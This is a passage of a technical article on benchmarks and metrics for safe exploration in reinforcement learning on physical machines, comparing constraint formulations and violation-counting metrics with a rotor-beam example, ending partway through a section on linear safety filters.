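# Benchmarks and Metrics for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning on Physical Systems

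## What safe exploration means on a physical system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control something by trying actions and observing how well they turn out. Researchers usually train agents in simulation, where a bad action does no physical damage. On a physical machine, a bad action can burn out a motor or injure a person nearby. Safe exploration means keeping the machine within stated safety limits while the agent is still learning. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) posed the problem for industrial plants such as gas turbines. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) still describes safety as an open problem in the field, especially during training.

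### The learning loop

The running example is the Quanser Aero 2, a small laboratory machine with two rotors mounted on a pivoted beam. With sideways rotation locked, the beam can only tip like a seesaw, so it has one degree of freedom, its pitch. A single voltage between −24 and +24 volts drives both rotors (Langschwert, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems*). The maker allows 45 degrees of pitch either way, but in this example the beam must stay within 30 degrees of level.

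Learning proceeds in time steps, which here last 0.1 seconds. At each step the agent observes the state (the beam's pitch and how fast it is turning), picks an action (a voltage) and receives a reward, a number that grows as the beam gets closer to a target angle. The agent picks its actions according to a rule called the policy, written π. An episode ends after a fixed number of steps, say 500, and the beam goes back to a starting position for the next one. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

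To learn, the agent must sometimes take actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (da Silva Lima and Bessa, 2026) uses a typical method on a simulation of this same beam. During training, the policy produces a bell curve over possible corrections to a conventional controller, the agent draws one at random, and the algorithm makes draws that turned out better than expected more likely in future. At the start of training, the spread of the curve, passed through the control law, amounts to about 8 volts of random variation in the motor command. After training, the agent uses the middle of the curve instead of a random draw. Hans and colleagues had already pointed out that a method that picks actions partly at random always has some chance of picking a damaging one. *Machine Learning*, an overview by the German research organisation Fraunhofer,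 gives this as the reason such learning largely stays in simulators and controlled settings.

### Four requirements that share one word

The usual way to write safety into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration. It keeps the reward for the task apart from one or more costs that record unsafe events:

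$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return under policy π, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $c_i$ over an episode, and $d_i$ is the budget the designer sets for that cost. The beam needs only one cost, $c_t$, which is 1 at a time step where the pitch θ is beyond 30 degrees (a violation) and 0 otherwise. $J_c$ is then the expected number of violations per episode.

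A budget on expected cost is only one of the things that papers mean by "safe". At least four requirements go by that name.

| Requirement | For the beam |
|---|---|
| Expected cost under a budget | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$ |
| Limit on the probability of violation | $P(\lvert\theta_t\rvert > 30^\circ \text{ at some } t) \le \delta$ |
| No violation at any step | $P(\lvert\theta_t\rvert \le 30^\circ) = 1$ for every $t$ |
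| No entry into a state from which violation is unavoidable | $s_t \notin \mathcal{N}$ for every $t$, where $\mathcal{N}$ holds every pair of angle and speed from which no sequence of voltages keeps the beam within 30° |

Two policies can have the same expected cost but violate a limit in different ways. Suppose policy A tips the beam past the limit to 31 degrees for one step in every episode. Policy B stays within the limit in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining one it leaves the beam at 35 degrees for 100 steps. Both average one violating step per episode, so both meet a budget of d = 1. Under a 5% limit on the probability of a violation in an episode, A fails because it violates in every episode, while B passes with 1%. Which policy is worse for the machine depends on whether many small excursions damage the bearing more than one long one, which the expected cost does not measure.

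Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of any violation in an episode is at most the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 expected violations per episode therefore guarantees a violation probability of 5% or less. A low probability doesn't guarantee a low expected count, however. Policy B has a violation probability of 1% but an expected count twenty times that budget. For robots, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a well-chosen cost can imply a limit on the probability of collision, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

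A budget on expected damage also does not limit how much damage varies between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) includes a toy problem in which one action brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy takes that action five times and stops, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If only the average is limited to 5, the best policy takes the action with probability 5/6 each time and otherwise stops. About one episode in six then ends with no damage, and about as many end with 10 units or more.

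In practice, "safe" can mean anything from fewer constraint violations to none. Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber (2026), in *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report a substantial reduction in violations on a simulated one-degree-of-freedom helicopter with strict pitch limits. Langschwert and colleagues describe an agent that violated the limit in 6 of 800 evaluation episodes (0.75%) as operating safely. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by contrast, deals only with constraints that must hold with probability one, even during training.

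### The point of no return

A ban on violations at every step sounds as strict as a requirement can be. But a beam has momentum, and a controller that looks only at the present angle will find out too late. da Silva Lima and Bessa model the beam's motion as

$$I_p \ddot\theta + M_b\, g\, D_m \sin\theta = 2 K_v D_t V$$

where the first term is the moment of inertia times the angular acceleration, the second is gravity pulling the beam back towards level, and the right-hand side is the torque of the rotors at voltage V. With their parameters, full voltage gives a torque of 0.038 newton-metres, and gravity contributes 0.035 at 25 degrees.

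Suppose the beam passes 25 degrees on its way up. The best any controller can do is apply full reverse voltage at once, so that rotors and gravity brake together. The fastest swing that this can stop by 30 degrees is the one whose kinetic energy equals the braking work over those 5 degrees:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} I_p\, \omega^2 = 2 K_v D_t V_{\max}(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + M_b\, g\, D_m (\cos\theta_0 - \cos\theta_1)$$

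With $\theta_0 = 25^\circ$, $\theta_1 = 30^\circ$ and $V_{\max}$ = 24 volts, ω is about 45 degrees per second. A beam that passes 25 degrees at 40 degrees per second can still stop just short of 29 degrees. At 60 degrees per second, it peaks near 33.6 degrees whatever the controller does, so a violation is already certain when the beam passes 25 degrees, even though none has happened yet.

By the same equation, an agent that starts level and at rest and simply holds full voltage reaches 25 degrees at about 52 degrees per second, which is above the 45 degrees per second from which the beam can recover. The model ignores friction, which would make recovery easier, and motor lag, which would make it harder. If the reverse voltage arrives one time step late, the highest recoverable speed falls to about 29 degrees per second.

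In 2008, Hans and colleagues defined a transition as fatal if its reward falls below a safety threshold, and a state as supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. A state is critical if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. At 25 degrees, the beam is supercritical when moving at 60 degrees per second, critical at 40 and safe at rest.

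Their test case, a simplified gas turbine whose combustion chamber can start to hum destructively, has the same trap in a less obvious form. With fuel at 0.95 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and humming at 1, their formulas give a reward of about 3.6, three times the best policy's average. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming crosses the fatal threshold on the fifth step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) defines a state of its one-degree-of-freedom testbed as unsafe if it violates a constraint or lies past a "point of no return".

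Over an endless episode, never violating the limit is equivalent to never passing the point of no return. The two requirements differ when an episode stops early. A run that ends with the beam at 25 degrees and moving at 60 degrees per second contains no violation, even though the beam is about to exceed its limit. A designer can use only the second requirement to determine when a controller must start braking, because it depends on both angle and speed. Langschwert and colleagues approximate this requirement with a buffer. Their agent receives a small penalty from 30 degrees and a severe one from 40, so that it can learn to slow down in between. A buffer defined by angle alone will be too wide for a slow beam and too narrow for a fast enough one.

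### During learning, or only afterwards

A policy can meet any of the four requirements when training ends, even if it violated that requirement hundreds of times during training. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) distinguish methods that aim for safety during training from methods that violate constraints during training but produce a trained policy that respects them. In a simulator, violations during training do no physical harm. The 0.75% figure from Langschwert and colleagues is for finished agents, which they both trained and evaluated in simulation.

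Mestres and colleagues note that common CMDP algorithms generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Many of them turn the constraint into a penalty and raise its weight whenever the measured cost is above the budget, so the cost has to exceed the budget before the algorithm reacts.

A limit on the probability of violation per episode is little help in judging the safety of learning unless the number of training episodes is also stated. If every policy the agent uses during training has a 1% probability of violation per episode, then 1,000 training episodes will include ten with a violation on average, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000.

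### Reversibility as a rival definition

Everything above assumes that someone has specified a limit. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a definition that doesn't need one, in which an agent is safe if it can get back from every state it visits, so that every mistake is reversible. Ray and colleagues grant that this can be a good rule of thumb in some robotics problems, but they reject it as a general definition because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot can't undo drilling a hole or gluing two parts together, but that may be the job it was given.

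The beam shows the opposite problem. A swing to 33.6 degrees is a violation, but it is fully reversible because the beam comes back down. A test based on reversibility would miss it unless the swing broke something.

Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, use reversibility as a proxy for safety limits that nobody has specified. They explicitly assume that a system can never leave an unsafe state. Their algorithm simulates each proposed action, then searches for a sequence of actions that returns the system to within a small distance of its previous state. If it finds none, it rejects the action. They compared its judgments with the true safety labels over 300,000 short random trajectories of a simulated vehicle among obstacles. It never judged an unsafe state safe, but it judged safe states unsafe about 264,000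 times at a strict tolerance and 28,000 times at a looser one. The result is encouraging for problems where unsafe states are inescapable, but this simulation guaranteed that condition by ending the trajectory at a collision. The assumption fits a robot that has flipped onto its back much better than a pitch limit, which a robot can exceed and then recover from.

### The case for and against written constraints

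Ray and colleagues give two reasons why adding a penalty for violations to the reward is not enough. First, the designer cannot work out, before running the algorithm, which penalty corresponds to the safety level she wants. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a well-chosen fixed penalty shapes the final policy without ensuring safety during training.

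Later work by Langschwert and colleagues illustrates the first reason, although that was not its aim. They trained four kinds of agent on the beam with the same safety penalty and changed only which physical quantities the agent had to estimate. How well the penalty prevented violations depended on the task. The share of evaluation episodes with a violation ranged from 0.3% for one task to 16.8% for another, a rate they call unsuitable for hardware.

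The main objection to constraints comes from research on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. A designer can misspecify a cost just as easily as a reward, so writing constraints by hand only moves the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that the two lines of work are compatible, because any technique that learns a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes the safety part easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks. For example, a cost for striking a person still applies when a robot switches to assembling a different product, even though the reward for assembling the old one may be useless.

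This is a reasonable reply, but it still depends on somebody getting the cost right, which was the central point. That is harder than it looks, even for the beam. The maker's limit is 45 degrees, but Langschwert and colleagues chose 40 as the critical limit and found their 30-degree warning threshold by trial. A cost based only on pitch also doesn't account for the motor overheating.

### What hardware adds

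Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) observe in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that an agent in a simulator can observe the full state, with no delay and no consequences for a bad choice. A physical device offers none of these advantages. Its motors and joints wear, usually with no sensor to record it, so the machine has changed slightly by the end of training. Often there is only one machine. A simulator resets instantly, but a real beam has to travel back to its starting position and can exceed its limit on the way.

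The log contains only readings of the system's state, never the true state itself. If each angle reading can be off by half a degree, a speed computed from two readings 0.1 seconds apart can be off by 10 degrees per second, which is a large error when the point of no return is 45 degrees per second. The beam can also pass the 30-degree limit and come back between two readings, so that the log doesn't show it, because under full reverse voltage an excursion a quarter of a degree past the limit lasts slightly less than 0.1 seconds.

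## How constraint violations are counted

To compare two training runs, researchers have to summarize each log as a number, even when the log is complete, and they disagree about which number to use. Three hypothetical runs on the beam show why the choice matters. Each run has 1,000 time steps of 0.1 seconds, split evenly into ten episodes, and contains 20 violations of the 30-degree limit.

- Run A exceeds the limit by half a degree on 20 isolated steps, two in every episode.
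- Run B exceeds it once, for 20 steps in a row during the sixth episode. The beam rises to 42 degrees, 12 over the limit, and comes back down.
- Run C has 20 isolated steps of half a degree over, like run A, but all of them fall in the first episode.

### Counts, rates and budgets

With a cost $c_t$ of 1 for each violating step, the simplest metrics are the number of violations and three ways of dividing it:

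$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t, \qquad \text{violations per second} = \frac{N}{n\,\Delta t}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \text{average episode cost} = \frac{N}{E}$$

Here n is the number of training steps, Δt the length of a step, E the number of episodes and $\rho_c$ the cost rate. All three runs have 20 violations, 0.2 violations per second, a cost rate of 0.02 and an average episode cost of 2, so none of these metrics distinguishes them.

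Whether violations are divided by steps or by time matters when robots run at different control rates. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives fall counts for simulated robots during preliminary training. Ant, a generic four-legged robot with steps of 0.05 seconds, fell 17,723 times in 2 million steps. Go1, a model of a commercial robot dog with steps of 0.01 seconds, fell 5,469 times in 5 million steps. Ant fell about eight times as often per step, but only 1.6 times as often per hour of robot time (about 640 falls against 390). The hourly rate is the more useful one for estimating how often someone would have to pick the robot up.

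A violation is also different from a budget exceedance, which is an expected or average episode cost above the budget d. If d is 2, all three runs meet the budget on average despite their 20 violations. Papers use almost the same name for both ideas:

- In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), the "violation rate" is the share of evaluation episodes with at least one violation. Applied to the training episodes here, it is 100% for run A and 10% for B and C.
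- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use "violation rate" for the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget. That is 0% for run A and 10% for B and C.
- The "violation frequency" in *CSPO* (2026) is the share of epochs (rounds of training) whose average cost exceeds the budget, and it leaves out the first 30% of training. With one episode per epoch, it is 0% for A, 14% for B and 0% for C, whose violations all come too early to count.

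Run A therefore has a violation rate of 100% or 0%, depending on the paper.

### The dispute over cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommended cost rate, $\rho_c$, as the measure of how much harm an agent does while it learns, a choice they called "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argued that a lower cost rate corresponds directly to fewer unsafe events, and they preferred it to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. With an average episode length of $T_{ep}$, the average training episode met the budget $d$ if and only if $\rho_c T_{ep} \le d$. For the three runs, $\rho_c T_{ep}$ is 0.02 × 100 = 2.

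The main alternative was to add up only the cost above the budget. Ray and colleagues rejected it because a given amount of cost typically carries the same risk whether or not it falls under the budget. With a budget of 25 violations per episode, an agent that averages 24 and an agent that averages none would both have zero excess, even though the first puts the machine at risk far more often.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of cost rate. First, a much longer run can have a low cost rate despite bad behaviour early in training. If run C continued for another 9,000 steps without a violation, its cost rate would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, but it would still have had 20 violations. Second, cost rate ignores oscillation. A run whose episode costs alternate between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, although they agreed that the unstable run is clearly less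 desirable. On balance, they still thought cost rate was a good measure.

The weakest part of the argument in "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is the premise that equal sums of cost mean equal risk. This is close to true in Safety Gym, the simulated benchmark suite released with the paper, where many hazards are circles on the floor with no physical effect. It is much less convincing for a machine that can hit something. Exceeding the limit by half a degree on 20 occasions has the same total cost as one swing to 42 degrees, but only the swing comes within 3 degrees of the maker's limit.

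### Peaks and overshoot

Several later metrics can be read as responses to the problem of oscillation. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, describes oscillation by the largest violation during training and how often the cost stays below the budget. The largest episode cost is 2 for run A and 20 for runs B and C. *CSPO* adds "time to safety", the number of epochs from when the cost rises above the budget to when it returns to it.

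A maximum is useful only if the analysis keeps extreme values. The plots in OmniSafe's case study omit data points beyond three standard deviations. If 999 episodes each have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 400, the standard deviation is about 12, so such a filter would remove the only episode that needs investigating.

For trained policies, Ray and colleagues did use excess above the budget, in a normalised form that they could average over different tasks:

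$$\bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^{E} - d)}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-6}$$

$J_c^E$ is the final episode cost of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, which they trained on environment E without a constraint. A score of 0 means that the agent meets the budget, and a score of 1 means that it exceeds the budget by as much as an agent that ignores safety. When computed at the end of training, as in their main results, the metric doesn't measure violations during training. A very small denominator can also inflate the score. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer suite of simulated safety tasks, reports that even unconstrained PPO ended within the budget on the easiest level of one task. On such a task, the formula divides by one millionth, so a policy one unit over budget scores a million.

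Tomilin and colleagues apply the same clipping throughout training. Their cumulative violation is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's measured episode cost after t training steps, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ mark the start and end of training. The run that alternates between 0 and 50 under a budget of 25 scores 0.5, while the steady run at 25 scores 0. In a *CRAX* task where a simulated humanoid has to stay below a speed limit, three of the four methods they compared exceeded the budget during training, although all four met it at the end.

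Cumulative violation is zero for any run that stays just under budget, a weakness that Ray and colleagues predicted. It is also undefined for a budget of zero, so it can't be used when no violations are allowed.

### When good episodes cancel bad ones

Clipping each term before adding gives a different result from adding first. The theoretical literature calls these strong and weak measures of cumulative violation:

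$$\text{strong} = \sum_{k} \big[J_c(\pi_k) - d\big]_+ \qquad\qquad \text{weak} = \Big[\sum_{k} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big]_+$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode k and $[x]_+$ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Under the weak measure, an episode below budget earns credit that offsets an episode above it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) called these offsets "error cancellations". Treat each episode's cost as its expected cost, and run C exceeds its budget of 2 by 18 in the first episode, then earns 2 units of credit in each of the other nine. Its weak violation is 0 and its strong violation is 18. Run B has the same two values, and run A has 0 for both.

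*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that an algorithm with zero weak violation may keep compensating for unsafe episodes with overly cautious ones. A guarantee on the strong measure rules this out for most episodes, but such a guarantee is harder to prove. Weak measures are still used, for example in the experiments of *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), which average the cost over 48 episodes per iteration, sum the differences from the limit over all iterations, and clip only the final total.

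Letting episodes with few violations offset episodes with many is reasonable when harm adds up. If each violation wears a bearing by the same small amount, the total wear is what matters, and an episode with few violations leaves more of the allowance for later. Offsetting makes no sense for collisions, because a week without a collision does not repair the damage from the last one.

For a single fixed policy, letting safe steps offset unsafe ones can enforce a strict limit on violations. For episodes of 500 steps and a permitted violation probability of 5%, Mestres and colleagues assign a cost of 0.9999 to each unsafe step and −0.0001 to each safe step. An episode with one violation then totals 0.95 and a clean episode totals −0.05, so a policy needs at least 19 clean episodes for every episode with a violation to average zero or less, which matches the 5% limit. This works because the average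 describes one policy. The policy changes during training, and the good behaviour of a later policy does not make an earlier one safer.

Offsets can also occur between the steps of one episode, if the cost is a matter of degree. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, rule these out by clipping at every step:

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(c(s_h^k) - \tau\big)_+$$

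where $s_h^k$ is the state at step h of episode k, K and H are the numbers of episodes and of steps per episode, c is a graded cost and τ is the limit on it. If c is the pitch in degrees and τ is 30, runs A and C each total 10 (20 steps at half a degree). Run B totals about 160, because its excess averages 8 degrees if the swing follows a parabola. This is the first metric here that reflects how far the beam went.

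### Size and duration

A sum still mixes size with duration, since one step at 10 degrees over the limit adds as much as 20 steps at half a degree over. Some papers report size and duration separately. *CALOS* (2026) tested controllers for a simulated four-rotor drone that had to keep its roll and pitch within 60 degrees. The tests started the drone far from its intended path, which had not happened in training. With one version of the paper's safety layer, violations lasted at most 3 steps in a row, at the start of the flight. A comparison method reached 180 degrees, which is upside down, and had violations lasting up to 27 steps in a row.

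For duration during training, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. Their reasoning is that a long violation does more harm than a few short ones and also teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. A rollout D is the set of trajectories, usually whole episodes, that the agent collects before the next policy update. For each trajectory τ (in their notation), $d_\tau^{max}$ is the longest unbroken sequence of steps with a cost, and $l_\tau$ is the trajectory's length:

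$$MCC_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \left(\frac{d_\tau^{max}}{l_\tau}\right), \qquad EMCC = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi}\left[MCC_D\right]$$

To calculate this metric, the researcher chooses a part of training, usually a third, and computes $d_\tau^{max}/l_\tau$ for every trajectory in it. The researcher then takes the largest ratio from each rollout and averages the highest fraction α of these values. With α = 0.1, the metric is the average for the worst tenth of rollouts.

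The table shows the metrics for the three runs, with a budget of 2 and one episode per rollout. For simplicity, EMCC is calculated over the whole run.

| Metric | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Separate excursions | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Episodes with a violation | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes over budget | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest episode cost | 2 | 20 | 20 |
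| CumViol | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Largest excess | 0.5° | 12° | 0.5° |
| Summed excess (degrees × steps) | 10 | 160 | 10 |
| Longest stretch | 0.1 s | 2 s | 0.1 s |
| EMCC, all rollouts | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| EMCC, worst tenth | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Cost of last episode | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each run is safest by at least one of these metrics. Run A has the lowest cumulative violation, run B the fewest separate excursions and run C the lowest EMCC over all rollouts. Run B is probably the worst for the beam's owner because of the 42 degrees. Run C looks better than run A despite its higher cumulative violation, because its agent stopped violating the limit after the first episode, while run A's agent was still violating it in the last.

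Eckel and colleagues found a similar case in their own experiments. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small navigation task they designed, the constrained algorithms CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.20 in the last, while WCSAC's never fell below 0.50. They concluded that CPO explored more safely, which seems right as far as the duration of violations is concerned. However, CPO's final policy was unsafe, averaging 8.28 cost steps per episode against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01.

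As Eckel and colleagues point out, EMCC can be low even when an agent violates the constraint in every episode. In the same task, an agent trained with a third algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, learned to cross the forbidden region in every episode. Its EMCC in the last third was 0.19, the lowest of the five algorithms, because the crossing took only about nine of the 50 steps. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the episode cost, which stayed above the limit for this agent.

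The metric also depends on how many episodes make up a rollout, because it takes the maximum within each rollout. If run B's ten episodes formed a single rollout, its EMCC would be 0.20 instead of 0.02. In the experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected at least ten episodes per rollout, while the other algorithms collected one. This difference raises CPO's score relative to WCSAC's, which makes CPO's lower score more notable.

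Episode cost can be low merely because episodes end early, and dividing by the trajectory's length solves this problem. Suppose a hopping robot breaks its speed limit at every step and falls over after 20 steps. Its episode cost is 20, within a budget of 25. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps and breaks the limit on 30 of them has a cost of 30, which exceeds the budget. EMCC is 1 for the robot that fell and at most 0.03 for the other. Eckel and colleagues observed a milder version of this in a simulated hopper early in training, where the algorithm with the lower episode cost had much shorter episodes and a higher EMCC.

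### Averages that meet the budget

A method can meet its budget on average but exceed it in many individual episodes. On one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated driving tasks, with a budget of 25, one of their methods had an average training cost of 24.51, but 51% of its training episodes exceeded the budget. This is roughly what to expect when a method adjusts its penalty until the average cost matches the budget, because individual episodes then fall both above and below it.

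Zhang and colleagues also report a "violation magnitude", which they define as the average excess among episodes that exceed the budget. Their figures don't seem to fit this definition. On another driving task, one method has an average cost of 39.47, which is 14.47 above the budget, with 75.88% of episodes over budget and a magnitude of 15.77. Under the stated definition, the average cost could be at most 0.7588 × 15.77, or about 12, above the budget. The figures would fit if the magnitude were averaged over all episodes. In that case, readers who relied on the stated definition would underestimate how far the violating episodes exceeded the budget.

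The scatter can be much wider than in the driving tasks. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average is 10, well within a budget of 25, while one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They measure this with the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst share of episodes. For the worst tenth of 100 episodes, sorted from cheapest to most expensive, it is

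$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

which gives 100 in the example. In their tests of trained policies on a simulated navigation task, CPO had an average cost of 19 but a worst-tenth cost of 139. Tetteh and Fleming also explain why common training methods do not correct this. A Lagrangian method sets its penalty by the average cost, so it makes the same adjustment for any two policies with the same average.

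The worst-tenth cost is itself an average, so it has the same defect on a smaller scale. If nine of the ten worst episodes each have a cost of 20 and the other has a cost of 60, the average is 24 and the policy passes.

Averaging over seeds, the independent repetitions of a training run, can hide a bad run. For example, three seeds with average costs of 5, 10 and 57 have a joint average of 24. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the number of safe episodes out of the total, the safety of each seed, and the worst violation. It summarises the per-seed figure with an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters before averaging. The other two figures are necessary because this mean can leave out unsafe seeds. If six of eight seeds are safe in every episode and two are safe in only half, the interquartile mean is 100%, although one episode in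 eight is unsafe.

### A scratch and a wreck

Most of these metrics start from a cost of either 0 or 1, the default in Safety Gym. A robot that brushes a fragile object and a robot that drives into it at full speed both incur a cost of 1 for that step. The gentle contact may even cost more in total if it lasts more steps than the crash. Ray and colleagues also combine all the hazards into one signal, so a step with two unsafe contacts still costs 1. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used from the successor suite, Safety-Gymnasium, the cost is the sum of the separate signals, so such a step can cost 2.

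*CRAX* also includes graded costs. In one of its tasks, a walking robot must avoid hazards on its path, and the cost grows with the square of how far its foot enters a hazard, so grazing the edge incurs only a small cost. A fall adds a further cost.

A graded cost requires the designer to decide how much worse a large violation is than a small one. On the beam, a cost proportional to the excess makes one step at 12 degrees over the limit equal to 24 steps at half a degree over. If the cost grows with the square of the excess, it equals 576 such steps. Neither ratio is based on how beams break. A 0-or-1 cost counts every violating step equally, which is hard to defend as an estimate of damage but makes the count easy to check. Reporting the largest excess next to the count shows how severe the worst violation was without requiring the designer to choose a ratio.

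### Counting on hardware

On a physical machine, the count also depends on how often the experimenter takes readings. Run B's two-second swing produces 20 violations at ten readings per second. It would produce 50 at 25 per second, the control rate that *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) used on a small real quadrotor. The cost rate barely changes, because the total number of steps grows too, but a budget stated as a number of steps allows less time over the limit. *CRAX* applies a budget of 25 to simulated robots with steps of 0.008 to 0.05 seconds. Where each violating step costs 1, this permits 0.2 to 1.25 seconds over the limit per episode.

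Slow sampling also misses short excursions. If they occur at random moments relative to the readings, multiplying the number of violating readings by the step length still gives the correct time over the limit on average. But slow sampling undercounts separate excursions, and it underestimates the largest excess because a reading rarely coincides with the peak. Taking readings five times as often reduces the farthest the beam can swing past the limit and back between two readings from a quarter of a degree to about a hundredth of a degree, because the height of such a swing grows with the square of its duration.

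Sensor noise can add false violations to the count. Suppose the beam rests at 29.5 degrees, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees. About 2.3% of readings will then exceed the 30-degree limit. That makes about 23 violations in 1,000 steps, more than in any of the three runs, even though the beam never left its limits. Noise can also make one long violation look like several shorter ones. If the beam stays at 30.25 degrees for 20 steps, the chance that all 20 readings exceed 30 is only about 3%, so the longest stretch and EMCC will usually be too low. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by defining violations on the true cost, while the agent receives only a noisy signal of it. An experimenter with a real beam has only the noisy signal, unless she adds a second, more accurate sensor.

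The count depends on where the experimenter sets the limit. With the critical limit of 40 degrees that Langschwert and colleagues chose, run B has about 8 violations and runs A and C have none. With the maker's limit of 45 degrees, no run has any. A limit well inside the device's range lets the experimenter count near misses before anything breaks, but violating it is much less serious than violating the maker's limit. Sensor error requires an even stricter limit. If readings can be off by half a degree and the true pitch must not exceed 30 degrees, the experimenter has to count every reading above 29.5 as a violation, including many taken while the beam was within its limits.

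## Measuring safety when a filter corrects the learner's actions

Many experiments add a safety filter, which checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a violation. A count of violations then measures the safety of the learner and filter together. The experimenter can separately measure the safety of the actions the learner proposed.

The actions the learner proposes can differ completely from those the machine carries out. Suppose the learner on the beam proposes full upward voltage at every step of training, and a filter cuts the voltage whenever the beam gets close to 30 degrees. The log contains no violations, even though the learner has learned nothing about the limit. To detect this, the experimenter has to record each proposed action next to the one the machine carried out. How to interpret a difference between them depends on how the filter works.

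### The linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a filter that needs only a few arithmetic operations per step. It predicts how an action a will change the quantity that has to stay below a limit C:

$$c(s,a) \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the baseline value and $g(s)$ is the sensitivity, which a small neural network learns from logged data. The filter then chooses the action closest to the proposal for which the prediction does not exceed C. If at most one limit matters at a time, the solution is

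$$\lambda = \left[\frac{g^\top a + \bar c - C}{g^\top g}\right]_+, \qquad a^* = a - \lambda g$$

where λ is zero if the proposal is acceptable.

On the beam, let actions run from −1 to 1, with 1 for full upward voltage. Without any action, the pitch at the next decision will be 28 degrees, and each unit of action adds 4 degrees. (With the beam's parameters, this is roughly right if decisions are 0.3 seconds apart instead of 0.1.) The learner proposes 0.9, so the predicted pitch is 28 + 4 × 0.9 = 31.6 degrees, which is 1.6 degrees over the 30-degree limit. Then λ = 1.6/16 = 0.1, and the corrected action is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, which gives a predicted pitch of exactly 30 degrees.

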